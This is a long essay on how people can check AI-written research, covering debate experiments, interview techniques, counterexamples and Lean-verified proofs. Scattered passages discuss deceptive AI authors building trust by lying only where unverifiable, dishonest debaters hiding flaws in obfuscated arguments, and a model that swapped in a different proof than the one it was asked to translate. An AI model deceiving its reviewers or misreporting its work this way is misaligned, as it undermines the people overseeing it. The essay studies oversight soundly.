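$$\frac{P(X \text{ accepts} \mid \text{true})}{P(X \text{ accepts} \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ accepts} \mid X \text{ accepts, true})}{P(Y \text{ accepts} \mid X \text{ accepts, false})}$$

The second fraction is 1 if $Y$ is as likely to follow $X$ when $X$ is wrong as when $X$ is right. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose an AI reviewer's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2. If a second reviewer, equally accurate and independent of the first, also accepted, the ratio would rise to 4. Adding a thousand copies of the first reviewer that always return the same verdict would leave it at 2. Different models trained on similar data probably fall between independent reviewers and copies.

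Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not always true. For example, disciples who chose their guru carefully provide some evidence that the guru is reliable. A copy of a model does not provide this kind of evidence, because it did not choose the model it agrees with.

An AI author's scores on standard tests are its closest equivalent to credentials. These scores measure what a model can do on questions with known answers, but a model that is able to solve a problem may not use that ability honestly.

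Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI author's closest equivalent to an interest is whatever its training rewarded. Outsiders seldom know what that was, and to find out how much it influenced models' behaviour, Højmark and colleagues had to retrain the models to hold false beliefs.

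Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about which expert to trust. A novice can't predict an eclipse but can watch the sky and see whether the astronomer was right. AI systems are easier to test in one respect, because a reviewer can ask a model hundreds of questions in an afternoon, while a juror can't test an expert witness. But success on checkable questions may not carry over to an unfamiliar one, and a deceptive author could build a good record by lying only when the reviewer can't check. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people often gave up correct answers when an adviser with a perfect record misled them.

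### Questions the author did not expect

Goldman's novice mostly listens, but an interviewer can ask questions that are harder for liars than for truth tellers. Aldert Vrij and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people about a lunch in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten there together, and others had only agreed to say so. The liars gave matching answers to obvious questions, such as what they had done there, because they had prepared for them, but they had not prepared to say where things were in the room or to draw it. By comparing partners' answers to the unexpected questions, and especially their drawings, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the liars and truth tellers.

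Another technique is to hold back evidence. If the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on a bag, an innocent suspect asked for a full account will usually mention having moved it. A thief who doesn't know about the fingerprints is more likely to avoid the subject or deny touching the bag. An interviewer who reveals the fingerprints at the start gives the thief a chance to invent an innocent explanation. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) taught some police trainees this technique before they questioned people about a mock theft. Those trainees judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for trainees who hadn't been taught it.

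A reviewer of AI work can use both techniques. The reviewer can rerun one of the author's experiments before asking how it turned out, or ask several sessions of the model the same unexpected question without sharing answers between them. For a proof or a method, the reviewer can ask the author to apply it to a new case whose answer the reviewer already knows.

Questioning is unlikely to work as well on language models as it does in human interviews. Language models contradict themselves through ordinary error, so a contradiction is weaker evidence of deceit than it would be from a person. Two sessions of the same model may also invent the same false detail, which two people questioned separately would be unlikely to do.

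### How debate is supposed to help

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second AI system could do the cross-examination. In a *debate*, two copies of a model receive opposite answers to defend. Usually, each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's, then they reply to each other, typically for a few rounds. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. When developers use debate for training, the winner earns a reward. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a single answer, which experimenters make wrong half the time. The judge can often ask the model questions but hears no opponent.

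Debate relies on the idea that a falsehood is harder to defend than to refute, because every step of the argument for it has to hold up and an opponent needs to find only one error. Suppose a false conclusion rests on an argument of 1,000 steps, far more than the judge can check. The opponent picks out the block of 100 steps that contains the error, then the ten steps within it, then the step itself. After these three rounds, the judge has to check only one step.

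This advantage depends on whether the opponent can find the error and the judge can recognise it. A false claim can also be simpler and more appealing than the truth, so experiments are needed to show whether debate helps in practice.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In the first experiments, by Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022), short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results with human debaters who had read the story and judges who had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

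In the last two studies, the debaters could quote passages that the judge could not otherwise see, so some of the benefit may have come from the quotations rather than the arguments. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

They also tested *open consultancy*, a fairer form of consultancy in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. Debate had no consistent overall advantage over it. With debate, judges did better when the model's preferred answer was wrong and worse when it was right, as one would expect if debate simply made judges harder to persuade.

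### Newer experiments

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4–10% more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, by up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims, but sceptics who began with wrong answers also improved, by 4.7%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people each judged one case about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued the cases. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy stayed at about 50%.

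The judges began below chance, which makes the gain less impressive. Judges who dropped a mistaken belief and guessed at random would also improve, to 50%. The percentages fit a group of about 92 judges, and with a group that size, the true final accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Debate evidently weakened false beliefs, but the experiment does not firmly establish that it helped people find the correct answer.

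Carro and colleagues also recalculated the results as if small groups of judges had voted after the debate. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% if more confident judges had more weight. When real groups discussed the case after the debate, their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after).

Debate had mixed results for AI judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Discussion among similar experts can lead them to agree on a wrong answer. In discussions among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

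Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a format closer to ordinary review. One model proposes a solution to a coding problem or logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this format with open consultancy, which has no critic.

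In three of five combinations of models, the critic cut the judge's false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points without much change in false rejections. The judge therefore got better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, rather than just becoming stricter. In the other two combinations, debate made no detectable difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate failed, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken, summarising the disagreement as if it were testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and more capable models might have done better for other reasons.

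One independent critique, such as one identifying an input on which the program fails, provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A reviewer with limited time should therefore ask a capable critic for a specific objection and test it before arranging a long debate.

### When the reviewer knows the author's answer

Judges in most debate experiments don't know which answer the model prefers, but reviewers nearly always do, because the author has submitted it. They may trust that answer from the start. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied two simple kinds of help in this situation.

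Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone, and suggested that this was partly because people cross-examined the model. The version of *Confirmation Bias* published at the AAAI conference (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and gives reason to doubt this encouraging result. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had taken fewer turns on average (4.5 against 5.6). Perhaps people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This would improve the score without anyone catching the model's mistakes, and would help less as models became able to answer every question their users could. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't show that questioning did harm.

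The first experiment used questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions, talked to an OpenAI model and answered again. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. Half the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers.

After the conversations, people who had not seen the two arguments were right 69% of the time, and those who had seen them 73%. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. The planned comparisons showed no overall benefit from seeing both arguments. In an unplanned analysis, people who had seen both were more accurate when the model was wrong and no less accurate when it was right. They also moved less towards the model's answer, multiplying the odds they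 gave it by about 2.9 on average, compared with 5 in the other group.

This exploratory result matters because a person who always accepts the model's answer scores 75% but catches none of its errors.

Questioning sometimes worked. In 72 cases, people answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's statements, worked out the answer from them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

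The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

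The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. This time the help made no significant difference even when the model was wrong. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten people who did the research with no AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

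Online research raised people's confidence in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among the later participants, who received $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

One of the Lojban questions shows why this is a mistake. The task was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options were identical except that one used *klaku* and the other *krixa*. GPT-4's explanation also covered the words for "at the funeral". Someone who looked those up would find that GPT-4 was right about them, but this is no evidence for its choice, because both options contained the same phrase. The choice depended only on the meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*. A reviewer should find where the rival answers differ and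 check that point first.

These experiments tested two simple kinds of help and some fairly old models. They did not test multi-round debate, and Recchia and colleagues say the lack of an overall benefit reveals little about more elaborate methods.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Most of these studies count any rejection of a wrong solution as correct, whatever the reviewer's reason. Suppose a program fails on empty input, but a reviewer rejects it because they mistakenly think its sorting is faulty. The rejection counts as correct, but if the author rewrites the sorting, the reviewer may accept a program that still fails. The reviewer would also have rejected a correct program that sorted the same way.

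To measure this, researchers need solutions with known errors in known places, which are expensive because experts have to write or check them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with some questions on law. They contain long solutions, some correct and some flawed, mostly with expert notes on where the error is or what is wrong. An experimenter can ask a reviewer both whether a solution is flawed and what the flaw is.

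On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o spotted flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini but was worse at identifying the errors. One especially difficult set contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified what was wrong with 40.1% of these arguments, and human experts did so for 26.4%.

Those figures are low partly because it is hard to say what counts as the same fault, since experts often disagreed. A language model did the grading, and people or models had planted many of the errors. Errors that a deceptive author hides might be harder to find.

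### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could give a long argument made of plausible steps, at least one of them false, and the honest debater could not find the false one.

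For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals, and asserts for each interval that it contains no factor. At least one assertion must be false, but there may be no practical way to find out which. If only one is false, a critic who challenges an interval at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false one.

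In this case the judge could run the quick test too. In a subject without such a test, the critic could only insist that the argument contains a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument, and the judge could not tell the two situations apart. The person making the argument does not have to know where the flaw is either. Someone could generate many arguments for a false conclusion and keep one whose flaw no critic had found, much as selecting for reviewers' approval keeps the errors they miss.

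Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each is true, and does not have to find the false one. The prover then challenges the estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on a smaller claim until it reaches one the judge can check.

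In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 assertions a 99.9% chance of being true. A prover who also can't tell which one is false can't show that any particular estimate is too high or too low. The prover therefore can't win, although not knowing where the flaw was did no harm in an ordinary debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honest debaters can succeed under this method with about as much computing power as their opponents. The proof assumes that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly, and that correct claims have *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts. The argument about factors is unstable even when the number is prime. Its conclusion is certain if all 1,000 assertions are certain, but if each has an independent 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is only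 37%.

The method may therefore reject a correct claim if the author's only argument for it is unstable, though it still discourages false claims. The theorem also assumes that debaters play as well as they can, and training may not produce such debaters.

### Counterexamples in mathematics papers

A critic can spare reviewers much of this difficulty by producing an objection that is easy to check. For example, a single counterexample refutes a claim that every object of some kind has a property, however long the proof is. Reviewers don't have to find the faulty step or trust the critic.

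In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large search for such objections. He and his colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from recent mathematics papers and look for explicit counterexamples. They had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

| Most serious problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
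|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording that fails literally, though the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim that needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last row represents 39 papers in the earlier group and two in the later one. If the earlier rate had continued, the probability of finding two or fewer in the later group would be only about 1%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

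A counterexample takes far less work to check than a proof. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to examine a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. If the AI shows why a lemma fails for $n = 2$, for example, a reviewer needs only minutes to confirm the failure, but might need weeks to verify all of the paper's proofs. Five is a small sample, and Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed. He stresses that finding no mistakes is far weaker evidence of correctness than a computer-checked formal proof.

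Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because authors had started running AI checks and fixing what they found, though he says models may also be worse at finding errors in AI-generated arguments. Either explanation would make a search less reassuring when it finds no errors. Suppose 10 of every 100 papers contain a serious error and a model can find 6 of them. If every author uses that model and fixes what it finds, 4 papers will still be wrong, but a referee who runs the same model will find no errors.

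## Checks that do not require understanding the solution

Reviewers can test some solutions, like a critic's counterexample, without trusting whoever produced them. A *certificate* is evidence that proves a claim and is far easier to check than to find. Someone who claims that a 600-digit number is not prime can hand over two factors, and anyone can multiply them. The product doesn't depend on who found the factors, how they did it or how well they write. The check passes exactly when the certificate is correct, so the only remaining doubt is whether the reviewer made a mistake.

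### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He gave a counterexample he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Several people claimed proofs, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but each contained a subtle error.

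The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new position by adding and multiplying its coordinates. The map's *Jacobian determinant* at a point gives the factor by which it stretches or squeezes tiny volumes there. If the determinant is never zero, one can undo the map in a small region around any point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map. This is easy to prove with one coordinate, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

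Alpöge's map sends the point $(x, y, z)$ to a point with these three coordinates:

$$(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$

$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$

$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

If a map sends two points to the same place, it has no inverse, because an inverse could send that place back to only one of them. At the point $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $x$ and $y$ are both zero, so the first output coordinate is $z$ and the others are zero. The map therefore sends this point to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$.

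The point $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ takes slightly more work. Here $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$. The three coordinates are

$$-\tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94 \cdot \tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$$

$$-\tfrac32 + 3 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac{13}{2} - 3 \cdot \tfrac94 \cdot \tfrac12 = -\tfrac{12}{8} + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0$$

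$$2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$$

Both points therefore go to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. A third point, $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, goes there too.

The reviewer must also confirm that the determinant is constant. Algebra software does this by multiplying out the formula, and every term cancels except −2. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reports the same result. A reviewer who distrusts the software can instead calculate the determinant at a few random points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. If the determinant were not always −2, adding 2 to it would give a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 14, which can be zero at no more than 1.4% of those points. The chance of getting −2 at all three of three random points would then be less than three in a million.

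None of this explains why the counterexample works or how anyone could have thought of it. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, received the counterexample by email from a former student within hours of its discovery. Van den Essen accepted it but could not see how Alpöge had found it, and by September had worked out a way to find one using only elementary mathematics (van den Essen, 2026, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation four days after the post, and constructs further counterexamples in every dimension above two.

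The two-dimensional conjecture that Kraus stated remains open. The counterexample extends easily to higher dimensions, because a map can leave any extra coordinates unchanged, but there is no similar method for reducing it to two dimensions.

### What Lean guarantees

Few solutions have a certificate short enough to check by hand. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, depended on a long argument. A computer can check a long argument if someone writes out every step in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used program for this, a person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and a proof as code. A small component called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the theorem is true as stated in the code, even if no person has read the proof.

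A person still has to judge whether the statement in the code matches the intended claim. Lean's conventions can make this harder. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, it returns 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone could therefore prove in Lean that $n - (n+1) = 0$ for every natural number $n$, although a reader would expect −1. The proof would be valid, but the theorem would be about Lean's subtraction rather than ordinary subtraction.

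Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask before trusting AI-written Lean code. The first chance to apply them to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly prime numbers occur, came eight days later, on 20 November, when Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof written with Claude. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, reports that Alpöge added a four-page note but no ordinary paper, because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November.

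| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had examined |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? | Compared the two statements with two independent programs |
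| Is the proof valid? | Ran the exported proof through Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers |

A dishonest author could pass some of these checks by adding an axiom or changing a definition in the library. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) therefore also reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. Once reviewers know that the statement and the library are genuine, they don't need to read the other 17 million lines to judge them.

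Lean code is weaker evidence if nobody has applied these tests to it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Buzzard notes that about 45% came with some Lean code, but that nobody had yet systematically applied the tests to that code. A reviewer should find out exactly which theorem the code proves, because it may cover only part of a paper.

### Connes's conjecture and the review of objections

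Some counterexamples are much harder to check than Alpöge's map. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that in August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, with a Lean proof for each. One solution disproves a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Every group has an associated algebra, its *group von Neumann algebra*, and very different groups can share the same one. Connes conjectured that different groups never share one if they have a rigidity property called property (T) and also meet a technical condition.

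Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, describes the counterexample as an infinite list of distinct groups that meet Connes's conditions and share one algebra. A reviewer can't confirm this by substituting numbers, because it takes three proofs to show that the groups are rigid, that they differ, and that their algebras match. Lean can check all three, and the reviewer then has to check that the formal definitions of a group's algebra and of property (T) are the usual ones.

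An objection to a result like this needs review too. For example, Sorin Popa proved in 2007 that the groups of this kind that share an algebra can be labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. A reader who remembers only that the theorem limits their number might wrongly conclude that it rules out OpenAI's infinite list. Popa later asked whether the number always had to be finite, and the counterexample shows that it does not. To overturn a theorem that Lean has checked, an objector has to point to a wrong definition, an extra axiom or a fault in the checker. A gap in the accompanying written proof is not enough.

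Without a formal proof, specialists can disagree for years. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about adding whole numbers. Fukui recounts that in 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair, and that Mochizuki rejected their reading. His institute's journal published the proof in 2021, after a special committee that excluded him approved it, but mathematicians generally have not accepted it. Most outsiders cannot judge the proof or the objection.

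Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, also describes submitting a long paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the mistake, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem nearly always hide one, and suggested writing the proof in Lean. Fukui spent months doing so with AI coding agents. Lean accepted one step after another, but to formalise the last step, Fukui had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over and never proved. The reviewer had been right to doubt the paper just from how often such proofs fail, and Fukui found the gap by trying to formalise the proof.

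### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up, meaning some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. It published a written paper and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared parts of the two and found different arguments.

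They explain how this can happen with a much simpler theorem. Let

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

One theorem states that the polynomial $p(x)$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof, which factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked to write the same argument in Lean. At $x = 0$ that product is −1, whereas $p(0)$ is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean's check confirmed the theorem, but the proof the model was supposed to translate was still wrong.

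An AI system working this way keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. When a step in the written proof fails, the system has to find another way to prove the same theorem, and Lean does not check whether the code still follows the written proof. Suppose a system produces a valid Lean proof for 95% of true theorems whose written proofs are correct, and for 80% of those whose written proofs are flawed. A valid Lean proof would then establish the theorem, but it would multiply the odds that the written proof is correct by only about 1.2.

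In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function and its derivatives up to order $m$, using another function's derivatives up to order $m+4$. The closest results in the Lean code use derivatives up to order $m+5$, so Lean checked a weaker bound. The written bound still looks right. It requires the sum of $(1+|k|)^{-3}$ over all pairs $k$ of whole numbers to be finite. The number of pairs at a distance of about $r$ from zero grows in proportion to $r$, so their total contribution shrinks like $1/r^2$, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses a similar sum with the power 4, whose terms shrink faster, but using it requires the extra derivative.

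The other, larger mismatch is in a bound involving the fluid's pressure, which has a different form in the two versions and is proved by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. But they warn that a lemma in the paper could be false even though the theorem is true, which matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma for something else.

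Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can remove every ambiguity from mathematical writing, which they show is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This rules out an automatic translator guaranteed to be faithful to every text. People can still compare a particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did with help from GPT-6 Astra, although they found the work very time-consuming.

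*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that people should still referee all 166 pages of OpenAI's paper. It cites a leading journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, which requires experts to referee the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the usual way. The journal applied that rule to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. In that proof, a written argument reduced the problem to a computation, and the theorem depended on both. OpenAI's Lean proof covers the whole theorem, so refereeing the pages would test the explanation and the lemmas, not whether the theorem is true.

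### Correct answers to the wrong question

How often a valid proof misses the intended question depends on how carefully people have stated the problem. Feng, Trinh and colleagues measured this at Google DeepMind in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). In December 2025 they ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers in ordinary language and selected 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians reviewed those answers and could definitely judge 200 of them right or wrong.

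| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 wrong answers among these 200 and accepted the other 63, but only 13 of those 63 (21%) answered the question that Erdős meant to ask. Passing the check would still have been useful evidence, raising the odds that an answer was what people wanted by a factor of about 3.7. The other 50 accepted answers were hollow solutions, though in most cases the AI was not trying to exploit a loophole. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it often used a different but legitimate meaning of a technical term. Supplying those definitions would probably have prevented many of these failures.

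Problem 75 was harder to fix. Aletheia correctly solved a far from trivial problem, and the website had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that the original wording was flawed. A reviewer who compared the formal statement with the original text would have found a perfect match, and would have needed to know the subject to see that Erdős had meant something else.

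Of the 13 remaining answers, eight were already in the literature, and in five of those cases Aletheia had itself identified the earlier work. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they searched further and consulted outside experts. This search took them longer than checking the mathematics, and they caution that even these five solutions may already exist somewhere. They judged none of the five substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

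AI systems have improved since then, so the share of wrong answers would probably be lower today. But better mathematical ability alone would not correct a badly worded question, and formal checking does not show whether a result is new.

### Expert grading in First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids much of this ambiguity by using problems that their contributors have already solved. The solutions are unpublished, so each question is well posed and its answer is not available online. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four AI systems and had 30 experts grade the 39 resulting solutions. Two or three experts graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.

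The graders had to decide whether an error called for minor or major revisions. An error was minor if they felt no need to see the correction because they were confident that a competent mathematician could make it. They could not mark a comprehensible, correct solution below "minor revisions", however badly it was written. Other reviewers could use this rule to avoid rejecting correct solutions for poor presentation.

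For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One solution, to a problem about equations with random noise, took a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry.

The referees often noticed that the AI solutions gave great detail on routine steps and little on the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain it. The amount of detail in a proof is therefore a poor guide to its quality, and a reviewer with little time should start with the step that the rest depends on. Several solutions to another problem closely followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, even reusing its labels, without citing it. Those proofs could be correct and still misrepresent where their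 ideas came from.

A third batch followed in October, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results. ProofCouncil, the agent whose answers mathematicians in Zurich had assessed, solved nine of ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and the other three systems solved four, three and none. Scores for each problem ran from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a right one 1, a system that has probability $p$ of being right can expect a score of

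$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The author should therefore submit a proof only if the proof is more likely right than wrong. The system that solved three problems declined to answer five others, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. This scoring makes an author's decision to submit more informative, provided the author can tell which of its proofs are likely to be wrong.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

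In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which people read a proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to the 722 papers OpenAI released in October. They argue that a proof no person can read does not function as a proof, and that such papers waste mathematicians' limited attention.

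Part of their case is about definitions. Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces relates the numbers of corners $V$, edges $E$ and faces $F$:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a solid shaped like a picture frame the total is 0, and for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it is 4. Euler had not excluded such solids from his theorem that the total is always 2, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that did. DeMillo and Lipton infer that a computer can flawlessly prove the wrong version of a theorem. The 50 hollow Erdős answers show that this danger is real for AI-written mathematics. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) likewise argues that formal checking must end with a person judging what a formal statement means, and that this judgment matters more as people rely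 on it for more results.

That judgment can still be far easier than reading the proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts could examine it and the definitions behind it without reading Alpöge's code. Reviewers would have much less reassurance in a new field whose definitions nobody has tested. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) points out that in physics, someone must also decide whether the formal statement matches the physical claim.

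DeMillo and Lipton also object that the checker is itself software and may contain bugs. In 2026 people found several in Lean's kernel. DeMillo and Lipton report that the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and that an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it too. A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner agrees that the bugs needed a better answer than simply adding more checkers. Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. It was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker's bug unless someone had asked it to.

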